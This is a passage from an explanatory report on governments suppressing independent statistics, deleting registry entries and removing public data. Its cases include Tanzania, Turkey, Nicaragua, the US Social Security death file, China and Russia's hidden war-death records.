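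That September parliament tightened the law with *The Written Laws (Miscellaneous Amendments) (No.3) Act, 2018*. Nobody could now publish "statistical information" without the approval of the Statistician General, the head of the bureau. The Act defined the term so broadly that it covered almost any organized information from a survey, including opinion polls. Another clause banned statistical information "intended to invalidate, distort or discredit official statistics". The penalty was a fine of at least ten million shillings (then about $4,400), at least three years in prison, or both.

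The clause on discrediting official statistics could apply even to accurate rival figures. A researcher who correctly showed that the official growth figure was too high could have gone to prison, because the offence depended on the researcher's intent. The approval rule also let one official block every independent survey in the country.

Some people censored themselves before anyone threatened them. Media Ownership Monitor, a project that maps who controls a country's media, planned to publish GeoPoll's audience data on its website. It was unsure whether the new law applied, so it asked the bureau for permission in November 2018 and blacked out the numbers while it waited. It had published such figures in more than fifteen other countries.

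### The World Bank's money and the 2019 retreat

The amendments also threatened the work of the World Bank, Tanzania's biggest external lender, which produces its own statistics on the country. The World Bank's *Statement October 2, 2018* (2018) called the amendments out of line with international standards and said the Bank was discussing whether further support for Tanzania's statistical system was appropriate. A planned $50 million package for the bureau was at stake.

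The Bank was less firm in private. *New documents reveal more about World Bank and Tanzanian Statistics Act* (McIntosh, 2021) describes internal emails that the Bank released only after an appeals panel ordered it to. They show that the Bank's country director, Bella Bird, first objected in writing only days before parliament passed the amendments. When the public statement came out, she told Tanzania's finance minister that "the program continues as normal". But the Bank then refused an invitation to help write softer regulations because it thought the Act itself was the problem. It also coordinated objections from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and several donor governments. Tanzanian groups that opposed the amendments took greater risks, and the panel's ruling, *Access to Information Appeals Board Decision* (World Bank, 2021), notes that some had suffered reprisals.

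The statistics law's financial cost to Tanzania is hard to estimate. Kabwe told parliament that the World Bank had withheld more than $1.15 billion, while Africanews' *World Bank lifts aid embargo approves 450 million loan for Tanzania* (2019) put the figure at $1.7 billion. The law may not have been the only reason for the freeze, because the Bank had other disputes with Magufuli's government. Devex's *Tanzania education loan tests World Bank's influence* describes the Bank's alarm at the exclusion of pregnant girls from school and at a regional official's call for citizens to report gay people.

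The lenders' pressure probably hastened the retreat. In April 2019 Tanzanian officials announced a $1.7 billion financing deal after talks with the Bank in Washington. In June the head of the statistics bureau wrote to a Bank official that she hoped new amendments would reach parliament that month, "as it was agreed in Washington". Parliament passed them on 27 June, and the Bank approved a $450 million loan in September.

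Pressure from lenders had already worked to some extent in Argentina, which had fined an independent research group for producing a more accurate inflation estimate than the government's. The IMF censured the country over its figures in 2013, and a revised series the following year showed official inflation at twice the previous rate. Such pressure only works on a government that wants loans or lenders' approval.

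### What Tanzania still restricts

As amended in 2019, Parliament of Tanzania's *Statistics Act* (2015) gives everyone the right to collect and publish statistical information. People whose findings differ from the official ones must submit them to the bureau, but may publish them without waiting for an answer. LHRC, a Tanzanian legal centre that had challenged the old penalty in court, interprets the law the same way in *Status of Restrictive Provisions in the New Statistics Amendments of 2019*. The Citizen's *It is no longer a crime to publish statistics in Tanzania* (2019) reported that the bureau would keep something close to a final say over publication, and McIntosh concluded that the government could still block independent figures. Their accounts fit the government's original bill better than the law that parliament passed.

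If the bureau disagrees with someone's findings, it can publish a rebuttal or refer the dispute to a technical committee. The minister appoints all five members, though two must come from abroad, and the committee's decision is final. Anyone who publishes figures must also follow national standards, which the bureau writes. A general clause sets a fine of at least one million shillings or at least six months in prison for any breach of the Act that has no specific penalty. A prosecutor could try to use that clause against the publisher of a survey that fell short of the bureau's standards, even though parliament has deleted the offence aimed at independent figures. Surveys for official statistics still need the Statistician General's approval before they begin.

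### Turkey's rival inflation rates

Turkey's dispute is over the annual inflation rate. The official rate helps determine increases in public employees' pay, pensions and the minimum wage, so an understated rate saves the government and employers money.

In September 2020, a group of Istanbul academics founded the Inflation Research Group (ENAG) and began publishing a monthly price index alongside the one from TurkStat, the state statistics agency. *A tale of two methodologies* (Pinedo Caro, 2026) describes what followed. In May 2021, TurkStat filed a criminal complaint accusing ENAG of defaming it. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed TurkStat's chairman in January 2022, shortly after the chairman had alluded to pressure over the figures. That March, TurkStat put annual inflation at 61% and ENAG put it at 143%. The ruling party then drafted a law that would have imposed up to three years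 in prison for publishing economic indicators without approval. The draft does not seem to have become law, and ENAG has kept publishing.

TurkStat also made its own index harder to check. In April 2022 it stopped releasing the average prices of the items in its basket, the list of goods and services it uses to calculate inflation. With those prices, a shopper or a trade union could compare TurkStat's price for eggs with the price in a local shop, without building a whole index. DİSK, a confederation of trade unions, sued, and in March 2023 an Ankara court ordered TurkStat to publish the prices. TurkStat did not comply, and in June 2024 prosecutors dismissed a complaint against its managers. According to Bianet, a Turkish news site, an appeals court upheld the order in 2025.

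TurkStat argued that neither the United States nor European Union members publish the item prices behind their indexes, and that releasing about 600,000 prices would take an extra day of work each month. The comparison with other countries is somewhat persuasive. But one day a month is a small amount of work for figures that affect the income of millions of people, and TurkStat published average prices until 2022.

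TurkStat reported annual inflation of 30.87% for March 2026, while ENAG reported 54.62%. The official rate had fallen from 31.53% in February, while ENAG's had risen from 54.14%, according to Turkish Minute's *Turkey's official inflation rate slowed in March*. If a worker's pay rose by 40% over that year, she could buy about 7% more than before by the official figure (1.40 / 1.3087 ≈ 1.07), but about 9% less by ENAG's (1.40 / 1.5462 ≈ 0.91).

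### A third measure

Pinedo Caro, an economist at Betam, a research centre at Bahçeşehir University in Istanbul, studied the effect of the dispute on wages between 2015 and 2025. The usual way to find out what a wage can buy is to divide it by prices:

real wage = W / P

*W* is the wage in lira and *P* is the Turkish price index. With TurkStat's index, the average real wage rose by 75% over the decade. With ENAG's, which replaces TurkStat's only from September 2020, it fell by about 60%. Both calculations use the same wages, so the two price indexes must have diverged by a factor of more than four (1.75 / 0.40 ≈ 4.4).

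To get a result that depended on neither index, Pinedo Caro converted wages into euros and divided them by prices in the euro area:

real wage in euros = W / (E × P_euro)

*E* is the number of lira per euro. By this measure wages fell sharply between 2018 and 2022, then recovered and finished slightly above their 2015 level. He concluded that TurkStat had probably understated inflation before 2023 and that ENAG may have exaggerated the losses since then.

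The first conclusion is better supported than the second. A wage in euros shows what a worker could buy in Europe, which matches what she can buy at home only if Turkish prices rise in step with E × P_euro. If wages and prices in Turkey both rise by 50% while the euro rises only 20% against the lira and European prices stay the same, the worker can buy no more in Istanbul, but her wage buys 25% more in Berlin. Something similar happened in 2024, when official Turkish inflation was about 44% and the euro rose by much less against the lira. Part of the recovery in euro wages may therefore come from the exchange rate, in which case ENAG could be closer to the truth about recent years than the euro measure suggests.

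Even so, ENAG's figures may well be too high. The Istanbul Chamber of Commerce publishes a separate index for the city, which usually falls between ENAG's and TurkStat's. But ENAG's index has been useful even if it is wrong. It gave the unions and the opposition a reason to demand TurkStat's prices, and it gave Pinedo Caro a second series to test. For the years before September 2020, he had only the official one.

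International organizations can also repeat an official figure without mentioning that anyone disputes it. The International Labour Organization's wage report for 2024–25 put Turkey's real wage growth in 2023 at 38.8%, the highest among the economies it covered. The report used only official inflation figures and did not mention ENAG.

### Orders to firms and pollsters

Two private Chinese companies, China Real Estate Information Corp. and China Index Academy, published monthly data on home sales weeks before the official statistics appeared. On 30 November 2025 Bloomberg reported that the housing ministry had ordered both to stop publishing until further notice. Trivium China's *Authorities order property data firms to stop publishing developer sales stats* (2025) adds, citing Bloomberg's sources, that institutions that pay for the data could still receive it if they kept it confidential.

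If the sources are right, banks and large investors would still know how badly homes were selling, but families about to buy one would not. The order would also make official growth figures harder to check, since some outside estimates of China's economy rely on property data.

Russia has restricted its best-known independent pollster, the Levada Center, without banning polls outright. In September 2016, less than two weeks before a parliamentary election, the justice ministry declared Levada a "foreign agent", a label that brings extra reporting duties and legal risks. Before the 2018 presidential election, Levada stopped publishing its election polls because it feared that the authorities would fine it or shut it down as a foreign agent. It continued to poll on other subjects, including Vladimir Putin's approval rating.

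### Quality, panic and security

Governments most often defend these controls as a way to protect quality. A badly drawn sample can indeed mislead voters or investors. But an agency that finds an error can say so publicly, as the UN's statistical principles allow and as Tanzania's amended Act now provides. Prior approval lets the agency suppress the figures before anyone else can judge who is right. It also lets the agency rule on challenges to its own figures, which is hard to defend. The Center for Global Development proposed a rule for lenders: "if a government's statistics cannot be questioned, they shouldn't be trusted". A government that bans criticism may still publish accurate figures, but lenders would have no good way to check.

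The argument about panic is stronger for some data than for others. If people expect house prices to fall, they may delay buying, which pushes prices down further. Early sales figures could speed this up. But buyers who learn that the government has hidden the figures may assume something worse, and Trivium expected the Chinese order to deepen their distrust. Tanzania applied the same reasoning to disease in July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it banned online content about outbreaks of deadly diseases unless the authorities had approved it. A false report of an outbreak can cause panic, but the ban also covered true reports, which people needed to protect themselves.

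Security can justify keeping some numbers secret, such as the strength of army units. The Soviet armed forces extended this argument to the age and sex structure of the whole population. The argument is hard to apply to data on television audiences in Tanzania or egg prices in Ankara.

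## Registries that decide who legally exists and who owns what

A registry entry can cost someone money even if nobody believes it, just as Turkey's official inflation rate can. An official can take away someone's pension or house by changing an entry, without having to convince anyone that it is true.

Deleting a registry entry that creates a right, such as a Greek land title, can end the right itself, but a birth entry usually only proves a right. A Nicaraguan's child is Nicaraguan by law even if the birth was never recorded or the record is lost. However, banks, schools and border guards check the entry because they have no practical way to check the birth, so someone whose entry disappears cannot use the right.

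Deleting a person's birth entry can cause *civil death*, the loss of legal identity, and of the rights attached to it, while the person is alive. Suppose a clerk deletes a woman's entry. Her identity card works until it expires, but she cannot renew it without a birth certificate. The bank freezes her account because her card is out of date, and the pension office cannot find her. If officials compile the electoral roll from the civil registry, she loses her vote too. Her old university may refuse to certify a degree for someone it cannot identify. When her father dies, she cannot show that she is his daughter, so she might not inherit.

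### Nicaragua's erased citizens

Daniel Ortega has governed Nicaragua since 2007, and his wife, Rosario Murillo, became co-president in 2025. On 9 February 2023 their government flew 222 political prisoners to the United States. A judge read out the deportation order when they were already on board, and announced the next day that they had lost their nationality as "traitors to the homeland". Bishop Rolando Álvarez, who had refused to leave, lost his the same day, and 94 others, most of them already abroad, lost theirs on 15 February. In September 2024 the government flew another 135 prisoners to Guatemala, and a court took away their nationality too. That makes 452 people, only one of whom is still in Nicaragua, according to the United Nations Group of Human Rights Experts on Nicaragua (2025).

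Nicaragua's constitution prohibited taking nationality from anyone who held it by birth. Parliament passed an amendment in February 2023, but it took effect only in January 2024, so the first 317 people lost their nationality under a law that contradicted the constitution.

The UN group's full report (2025) describes how the Supreme Electoral Council, which runs the civil registry and the electoral roll, then removed the 452 from both. It also describes how officials deleted marriage records, erased the surnames of targeted parents from their children's birth certificates, and in some cases tore out pages containing birth entries.

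The UN group relied mainly on interviews and documents, and nobody outside the government can inspect the registry to count the deletions. *Exile and civil death* (2023), a report by FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, notes that the authorities had refused to give at least 43 of the first 317 people copies of their civil or university records, telling them the records "did not exist". A clerk could say the same about an entry that had been blocked but not deleted. Blocking leaves the applicant no better off, but a later government could unblock an entry much more easily than it could replace a torn-out page.

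FIDH also followed the case of Ernesto Medina, a former university rector who had inherited a house with his eleven siblings. The family sold it in 2022. After the ruling against him, the land registry refused to register the buyer because Medina's name was on the deed. The police then occupied the house and the state confiscated it, although the buyer had done nothing to offend the government.

Vilma Núñez, a human rights lawyer, had drawn a pension for 22 years. In March 2023 officials told her that her record was not in the social security system, and in June her clinic refused her monthly medication. When she challenged a separate order barring her from practising law, a court rejected the case because she had lost her nationality and civil rights.

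The pension office normally checks by video call that pensioners abroad are alive. In the cases the UN group documented, the office did not call some elderly exiles, then stopped their pensions because it had no proof they were alive.

Many more Nicaraguans have lost their papers without any court order. The UN group documented 318 who had been refused entry to their own country by August 2025, and consulates leave passport applications unanswered for years. Reed Brody, a member of the group, explains in Rivas's interview *Reed Brody* that these people have more trouble getting help abroad because they cannot prove that they are stateless (not treated as a national by any country). *El 97.5% de los trámites consulares de nicaragüenses en el exilio* (Largaespada, October 2026) reports that, in a study of exiles in five countries, 97.5% of the consular requests examined had received no favourable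 answer. Almost half of those surveyed avoided consulates for fear of reprisals.

Other governments have repaired some of the damage. Spain has given its nationality to 214 Nicaraguan exiles, former prisoners and deportees since 2023, including 46 on one day in October 2026, according to Civio's *Nacionalidad por decreto para 46 exiliados del régimen de Daniel Ortega* (2026). A Spanish passport lets them travel and work, but it does not restore their Nicaraguan pensions or automatically cover their relatives. Other exiles are worse off. *Exiled in Guatemala, Stateless Nicaraguans Live in Misery* (Barrera, 2026) describes a group stranded in Guatemala after the United States refused to resettle them. Human Rights Watch (2026) found that US immigration authorities had detained at least eight exiles whom Nicaragua had stripped of nationality.

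López Range argues in *The Odd one Out?* that this use of nationality law can further entrench an authoritarian government. Removing 452 names from the electoral roll can hardly have helped Ortega at the polls, because he had already secured re-election in 2021 through targeted repression, and on 19 July 2026 he announced that there would be no more elections, as Global Voices' *Weaponizing citizenship* (2026) reports. The measure probably helps him more by keeping opposition leaders from returning and by frightening other exiles, who still have papers and relatives to lose.

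### Other routes in Myanmar, Syria and Kosovo

Myanmar's government excluded most of an ethnic group, the mainly Muslim Rohingya, over several decades, whereas Nicaragua's chose its victims by name. Global Voices writes that a 1982 law stripped the Rohingya of citizenship, and cites the UN refugee agency's estimate that about 1.8 million are stateless. The law reserved full citizenship mainly for groups that officials considered settled in the country before 1823, and the official list of 135 such groups leaves out the Rohingya. But the law also let existing citizens keep their citizenship, so much of the exclusion depended on paperwork. When officials began replacing the old identity cards in 1989, many Rohingya handed theirs in and received no replacement. They later got temporary white cards, but in 2015, a few months before an election, the government cancelled the cards and their right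 to vote.

For many Rohingya families, the best remaining evidence was the household list, an official register of who lived in each home. Inspectors visited homes and struck absent people off the list. They often refused to add children whose parents had married without permission. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh, and many lost their lists when soldiers burned their villages. Myanmar then demanded proof of former residence from anyone who wanted to return. Bangladesh and the UN refugee agency registered the refugees, which created a record outside Myanmar's control, but Myanmar still decides which names to accept. In April 2025 it said it had confirmed 180,000 people from a list of 800,000 as eligible to return.

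Law 10 of 2018 let Syria's government take property without deleting anyone from the land registry. The government could declare a redevelopment zone and convert ownership there into shares in the project. Registered owners were supposed to receive shares automatically, while everyone else had 30 days to prove a claim. Millions of Syrians had fled, and many had lived in informal neighbourhoods that the registry never covered. A relative could file for them, but a power of attorney usually needed clearance from the security services, which opponents of the government were unlikely to get. In Homs, a fire had destroyed land registry files in 2013. Residents suspected the government, but nobody has proved who was responsible.

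After protests from abroad, the Syrian government extended the deadline for owners to prove their claims under Law 10 of 2018 to a year. It created few redevelopment zones under the law before it fell in December 2024, and more owners probably lost property to seizures under its counter-terrorism laws. The new authorities still have to decide what to do about titles that changed hands while the owners were away.

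In the spring of 1999, Serbian and Yugoslav forces expelled hundreds of thousands of ethnic Albanians from Kosovo, and guards at the border took their identity cards, passports and car number plates. A UN war crimes tribunal later treated these seizures as evidence of a common plan to expel them. When the forces withdrew in June, officials took many of Kosovo's civil and land registers to Serbia.

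The UN administration that followed could not wait for the books, so it registered residents again in 2000 and issued its own identity cards. The European Union mission handed over copies of the civil registers only after Serbia and Kosovo reached an EU-mediated agreement in 2011, and the copying took until 2014. Land records took longer, and in the meantime forgers used false powers of attorney to sell the homes of displaced people, many of them Serbs who had fled after the war. In 2016 Kosovo created an agency to compare scans of the old land records with the entries made since.

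### Living people in the American death file

The US Social Security Administration keeps a master file of everyone it has given a Social Security number. If a clerk enters a date of death there, its computers automatically add the person to the Death Master File, which banks, employers and other government offices use. Staff are supposed to enter a death only with evidence.

On 7 April 2025 the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, asked the agency to stop convicted criminals and suspected terrorists who were in the country illegally from using their numbers. Her department sent a list of about 6,300 immigrants, and within days the agency had recorded them as dead. The White House said these immigrants were on a terrorism watchlist or had FBI criminal records. Officials also told reporters they wanted the immigrants to leave the country voluntarily. The Washington Post found children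 as young as 13 on the list, and agency staff who checked some of the youngest found no sign of crimes.

Jeremiah Schofield, then a senior executive at the agency, described the events in a June 2026 disclosure to two senators, posted on the website of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2026). He refused to enter the deaths because nobody had any evidence of them, and the agency's lawyers agreed that entering them would be illegal. But the chief information officer, Scott Coulter, gave the job to his own staff and demanded that they finish it that day. They checked overnight whether names and numbers matched, and flagged about 40 discrepancies. Somebody in his office then gave everyone on the list the same date of death, 8 March 2025.

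A person whom the agency records as dead cannot legally work and can lose access to bank accounts, credit cards and benefits almost at once. To reverse the entry, she must prove in person at a Social Security office that she is alive, and she may wait weeks for an appointment. By 18 April nearly three dozen people, less than 1% of the list, had done so, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead*. In early June the agency changed the records so that no one on the list appeared as dead. It instead marked them as "unverified" in a system that banks use to check Social Security numbers, so some may still have had trouble opening an account.

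Schofield also disclosed a much larger plan. In late April 2025 the Department of Homeland Security sent a second list, with 2.7 million names. A colleague of his checked a random sample of 25, and as he remembers it, only two needed further investigation of their immigration status. None of the 25 was dead. If 26% of the people on the list had needed investigation, a random sample of 25 would include two or fewer of them only about 2.5% of the time. So if his memory is right, about two million or more of the people listed were probably in the country lawfully.

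Schofield says he listened on a speakerphone while Jon Koval, a former member of Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, DOGE, explained that the purpose was to make people on the list either leave because their lives had become impossible or come to a Social Security office, where immigration officers could arrest them. This is Schofield's account of a private call, but others in the room could confirm or deny it. As far as he knew, the agency had not marked the 2.7 million as dead when he retired in October 2025.

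### What slowed the deletions

Newspapers reported the American case within three days, and the agency reversed its action within about two months. Nobody has established who ordered the reversal or why. Staff refusals did not protect the people on the first list, because Coulter could give the work to another office. They may have mattered more for the second list, since they gave lawyers and managers time to object. In March, a court had also barred DOGE from seeing identifiable Social Security data, but Coulter, who had arrived with DOGE, became an agency employee a week later.

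The same two presidents control Nicaragua's courts and its registry. According to Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights; Nicaragua 2023*, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights demanded that Nicaragua annul the proceedings against Núñez. The demand had no evident effect. The UN experts want another country to take Nicaragua to the International Court of Justice. Brody thinks a ruling there would matter to Ortega's government, which is proud of its history at that court. But he estimates that a case could cost up to five million dollars, and says each interested government wants another to bring it.

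Kosovo recovered its registers because Serbia had lost control of the territory and later wanted something from the European Union. Myanmar has not faced pressure strong enough to force a similar concession, and it still controls the list of who may return.

### Digital registries and the means of repair

One command can change thousands of entries in a database, whereas an official has to visit a paper birth register to tear out a page, and doing so leaves a stub. Before the immigrants' case, the Social Security Administration had begun adding death dates for more than three million people who would have been over 115, in overnight batches of hundreds of thousands. At 300,000 a night, the same process could have covered the list of 2.7 million in nine nights.

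Centralized digital identity also spreads the damage, because when the bank, the clinic and the tax office all check one central number, a single change affects all three. If each kept its own list, an official would have to persuade or order each of them to remove someone. Backups that update every night give little protection because they copy the deletion too. An older copy that nobody can overwrite is much more useful.

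Central databases can also make repair faster. The American agency corrected some 6,300 entries together, and their identical date of death must have made them easy to find. But repair requires a system that keeps old values and logs who changed them, and a government willing to use it.

If the government won't restore a deleted entry, people have to rely on copies outside its reach. A certified birth certificate issued before the deletion can help an exile, especially if it carries a digital signature that anyone can check. Church baptism books, school registers and consular files abroad can also support a claim. None of these records can force a pension office to pay, so a court or a new government still has to restore the entry.

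A registry entry is easiest to restore when nobody else has gained from the change. If a living woman has been recorded as dead, correcting the entry takes nothing from anyone else. Confiscated houses are harder to return, because the Nicaraguan state has given some to people connected with the ruling party and rents out others. If the recipients sell, a court may one day have to choose between the family that lost a house and a buyer who paid for it in good faith.

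## Removing public records and databases from the internet

A government can leave a database intact and stop the public from seeing it. This takes far less work than burning files or sinking them at sea. An administrator deletes a page or changes a permission, and everyone loses access at once. Often nobody announces the change, and visitors get an error message that looks the same whether an official has hidden the data or a server has broken down.

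A state that takes records offline usually keeps its own copy, because ministries still need the figures. This makes removal easier to reverse than burning the records, since a later government can republish the data and a hacker can steal it.

Online publishing has also made some records more vulnerable to a single decision. Libraries owned the printed journals they subscribed to, but with a database they usually pay for access to somebody else's server. If hundreds of libraries rely on the same server, deleting a record there takes it away from all of them.

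### Journals, judgments and economic data in China

In a 2019 article in the *American Historical Review*, the historian Glenn Tiffert compared the printed issues of two Chinese law journals from 1956 to 1958 with the online editions in Chinese databases, including CNKI, the country's main academic database. The online editions lacked 63 articles, about 8% of the total and 11% of the pages. In those years Chinese jurists were debating whether judges should be independent and whether courts should presume a defendant innocent, and the Communist Party then denounced many of them as "rightists". A student who relied on the online editions could easily conclude that hardly anyone in China had argued for such ideas. Tiffert could detect the deletions only because some libraries had kept the paper issues, which many libraries now discard to save space.

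Publishers outside China can be pressured to block material for readers inside the country. In August 2017 Cambridge University Press blocked 315 articles and reviews from *The China Quarterly* in China, at the request of a Chinese import agency. Academics protested, and the press restored access within days.

In less than a decade, China's courts became unusually open and then began to restrict access again. The Supreme People's Court opened a website for judgments in 2013, which held more than 100 million documents by 2020. An anonymous activist used it to compile a list of people whom courts had punished for what they said. In 2021 the court began removing large numbers of judgments, and new uploads also fell, from around 20 million in 2020 to about 10 million in 2022 and 5 million in 2023. Late that year a leaked notice told courts to put their judgments in a new database that only court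 staff could use. After lawyers objected, the Supreme People's Court said publication would continue but had to protect privacy and prevent misuse of the data. Privacy is a real concern in cases such as divorces, but courts can protect it by removing names instead of withholding millions of documents.

Chinese officials have also stopped publishing hundreds of statistical series, including figures on land sales, foreign investment, cremations and soy sauce production, according to *How Bad Is China's Economy?* (Feng and Douglas, 2025) in The Wall Street Journal. Statistical offices everywhere drop series that few people use. That may be why the soy sauce figures disappeared, but it cannot explain why China stopped reporting youth unemployment in August 2023, after the rate had reached a record 21.3%. Officials resumed publication five months later under a new definition that excluded students,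 and the rate was 14.9%.

Cremation figures are even more sensitive, because outsiders can use them to estimate deaths from COVID-19 without relying on death certificates. In July 2023 the province of Zhejiang published figures showing that cremations in the first quarter, just after China abandoned its strict pandemic controls, were about 73% higher than a year earlier. The province soon took the figures down, but journalists had already copied them. Private data firms have also been ordered to stop publishing, so outsiders have fewer ways to check the records that remain.

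### Gulag cards and population tables in Russia

In 2018 the Gulag History Museum in Moscow accused the Russian authorities of destroying the registration cards of former labour-camp prisoners. The historian Sergei Prudovsky had discovered the practice when he could not get a peasant farmer's records. A card can be the last trace of someone's imprisonment, because camp officials normally destroyed a prisoner's file after release and kept only the card.

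The museum said that a secret 2014 order required officials to destroy each card once the former prisoner would have turned 80. The Moscow Times' *Russian Ministry* reports that the Interior Ministry denied the order existed and said it digitized every card it removed from the paper files. The Moscow Times also reported that a month later the ministry told Prudovsky it kept only the cards of people convicted under Article 58, the Soviet law on political crimes. Nikita Okhotin, a researcher at Memorial, objected that Soviet courts and police also used other articles and deportation orders for political ends. Both of the ministry's statements could be true if it scans each card before destroying it, but then the only copy is a file on the ministry's own computers, and historians have no original to compare it with.

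Moscow's Gulag museum closed in November 2024, when the authorities cited fire safety violations. In February 2026, the city's government announced that the building would house a museum of Nazi crimes against the Soviet people (Mazumdaru, 2026, *Russia to convert Gulag museum into Nazi crimes memorial*).

Russia has withdrawn current data much faster. The research portal To Be Precise counted more than 300 datasets removed from public access in 2025. *In Restricting Release of Statistics, Moscow Now Focusing Above All on Demographic* (Goble, 2025) summarizes the portal's finding that population data was affected most. Between May and July that year, the state statistics agency, Rosstat, stopped publishing nearly all its monthly figures on births, deaths, marriages and divorces. Regional registry offices took down their own tables around the same time.

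A demographer interviewed in Meduza's *No births, no deaths, no data* noted that Russia's removal of population data began just after a spring flu epidemic raised April deaths by about 15% nationally. Two fertility rates stayed online, apparently because Moscow uses them to judge regional governors. Nobody outside government can now check those rates against the number of births, so governors can more easily inflate them. Senior researchers at state universities can still see the hidden data if they keep it secret.

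### Counting Russia's war dead

The Russian government last gave a figure for its military dead in September 2022, when the defence minister put it at about 6,000. Journalists have since produced much higher estimates from public records, while officials have removed one source after another.

Two exiled Russian news outlets, Meduza and Mediazona, start with a list of the dead, which Mediazona, the BBC's Russian service and volunteers compile from obituaries, relatives' posts and local news. State propaganda is another source. The Kyiv Independent's *'Impossible to ban grief'* explains that schools and hospitals have to run social media pages and report patriotic events there, so a school that unveils a plaque to a former pupil also announces his death. By May 2026 the list held 217,808 names, but many deaths are never reported online.

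To estimate how many are missing, the two outlets use Russia's Probate Registry, a public database of inheritance cases. Meduza's *The deadliest year yet* describes the method. The registry gives each dead person's name and dates of birth and death, along with the date of the death certificate. Before the war, the number of cases for men of a given age bore a fairly steady relation to the number for women. The women's cases therefore show roughly how many men would have died without the war. In simplified form:

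war deaths = (M − E) / s

*M* is the number of inheritance cases for men in one age group and period, *E* is the number expected from women's cases, and *s* is the share of soldiers' deaths that lead to an inheritance case. The journalists estimate *s* by checking how many men on their list also appear in the registry. Suppose the registry has 400 cases for men in one age group who died in one week, and the number expected from women's cases is 100. If half the listed soldiers in that age group appear in the registry, the 300 extra cases represent about 600 deaths. The journalists must estimate the share separately for different groups, because a convict recruited from prison is less likely to leave property than a career officer.

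The registry also shows how long officials took to certify each death. Certification normally takes a day or two, but the number of long delays for young men rose sharply as soon as the full-scale invasion began in February 2022. Women's records show no such change.

For the first two years of the war, outsiders could check the result. The statistician Dmitry Kobak and his colleagues calculated excess male deaths from Rosstat's annual mortality tables, which do not depend on whether a family files for an inheritance. They estimated at least 64,000 war deaths in 2022 and 2023, reasonably close to Meduza and Mediazona's estimate of about 75,000. In June 2025 Rosstat refused to release the table for 2024, telling Kobak that a government directive prevented it.

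By then court petitions had become another source. Soldiers whose bodies are not recovered do not get an ordinary death certificate, so they were largely absent from the estimates. In July 2024 military units began asking courts in large numbers to declare missing men dead. Courts had previously received about 8,100 petitions a year to declare people dead or missing, nearly all about civilians. They received 22,900 in 2024 and 79,800 in 2025, according to Meduza's *Dead souls and counting*.

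On 17 December 2025 Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said the military had found 48% of its missing personnel. Mediazona combined this figure with the roughly 90,000 court cases and inferred that at least 180,000 bodies had been left on the battlefield, though this holds only if Belousov was counting court declarations as soldiers found. Within days, all such cases disappeared from court websites in 50 regions. About 70,000 cases were removed in December and another 10,000 by the end of January. Mediazona's *Russian losses in the war with Ukraine* cites a source who said the judicial department, which administers the courts, ordered the removal in a letter of 26 December, but Mediazona could not confirm that the letter existed.

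In April 2026 the department that publishes Russia's court statistics took down twenty years of them and said they were "temporarily unavailable", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Removes 2 Decades of Court Statistics From Public Access* (2026). In October it published its figures for 2025 but greyed out some rows to hide the data, including the number of petitions to declare people dead or missing, according to BlackSeaNews' *У Росії засекретили дані про позови щодо загиблих і зниклих безвісти*.

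### The estimate of 352,000

Journalists could still produce a new estimate after the deletions because they had been tracking the petitions since the invasion began. Mediazona's *352,000 deaths in four years* (2026), published that May, estimates that 352,000 Russian men aged 18 to 59 had been killed by the end of 2025. About 261,000 of these deaths were estimated with the registry method. The other 90,000 or so are men whom courts declared dead or missing, or whose deaths took at least 180 days to register for some other reason.

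The estimate for the second group is much less certain. Meduza and Mediazona found 52,000 extra inheritance cases with these long delays and assumed that such deaths lead to an inheritance case about as often as ordinary ones. The figure of 90,000 implies that about 58% of these deaths led to a case (52,000 / 90,000). They could not check that rate for missing men, who rarely have obituaries and so seldom appear on the list of names.

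The court petitions give a similar number. Subtracting two normal years from the total for 2024 and 2025 leaves

22,900 + 79,800 − 2 × 8,100 = 86,500

But some men were the subject of more than one petition. After removing every type of filing that could be a duplicate, Mediazona was left with about 61,800. Meduza acknowledges that its data most directly support a range of 52,000 to 61,900, and that both higher figures are probably too high. Using the lower range would reduce the total to between 313,000 and 323,000.

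The estimate also undercounts recent losses. Families usually open an inheritance case within six months of a death, and nobody can petition a court until a soldier has been missing for about six months. In May 2026 the estimate therefore still excluded many men who had died in late 2025 and all soldiers who had gone missing in the second half of that year.

The Probate Registry still seems to be open. In *Фамилия умершего и номер дела известны*, Goncharova (September 2026) warned that fraudsters were taking dead people's surnames and case numbers from the "open registry" to impersonate notaries. This is indirect evidence, and it doesn't show whether the dates of death and of the certificates, which the estimates also need, are still available. Closing the registry would make it harder for heirs and creditors to find out which notary is handling an estate, but officials could cite fraud as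 a respectable reason to restrict it.

### What the hidden database contained

On 1 November 2026 two hacker groups, the Belarusian Cyber Partisans and Silent Crow, announced that they had broken into Rosstat, Russia's state statistics agency. The agency confirmed the breach, according to The Insider's *Hackers say they stole 23 terabytes from Russia's state statistics agency* (2026). The hackers gave journalists a database of nearly all deaths registered in Russia since the start of 2021. Rosstat had stopped publishing the figures but kept collecting them.

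Mediazona's *Leaked Rosstat data reveals 500,000 Russian war dead* (2026) reports that almost every death appeared several times in the leaked files, because the system kept earlier versions whenever an official corrected an entry. Removing the duplicates left about 11.7 million deaths, recorded without names. The journalists compared these records with their own list, the Probate Registry, court rulings, other leaked registries and the statistics that Rosstat had published before 2025, and found that they matched. A forger would have had to make millions of invented entries agree with all these sources, including names on the list that Mediazona had not yet published.

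The records list at least 490,000 military deaths registered by the end of September 2026. This total is not directly comparable with the figure of 352,000, which covers deaths only to the end of 2025. But Mediazona used the files to recheck its earlier work and found it largely accurate, or too low for missing soldiers. Those who doubted the figure of 90,000 had mostly thought it was too high.

Other outlets using the same files counted between 474,000 and 499,000 registered deaths, according to Meduza's *A leak from Russia's federal statistics agency made it possible to estimate* (2026). They disagreed mainly about which causes of death to treat as military and how to handle incomplete entries. Estimates that include deaths not yet registered range from 611,000 to over 720,000. The lowest, by the outlet iStories, excludes anyone a court declared dead. Meduza's *More than 700,000 Russian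 troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026) notes that even Rosstat's database is not enough to establish the total, because the share of deaths that officials register late has grown sharply since 2024.

Rosstat's refusal to publish therefore kept the death records hidden for about seventeen months. Hackers could steal the records only because the state had not destroyed them. But the hackers lost their access at the end of September, and the public cannot count on another theft.

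### American data since 2025

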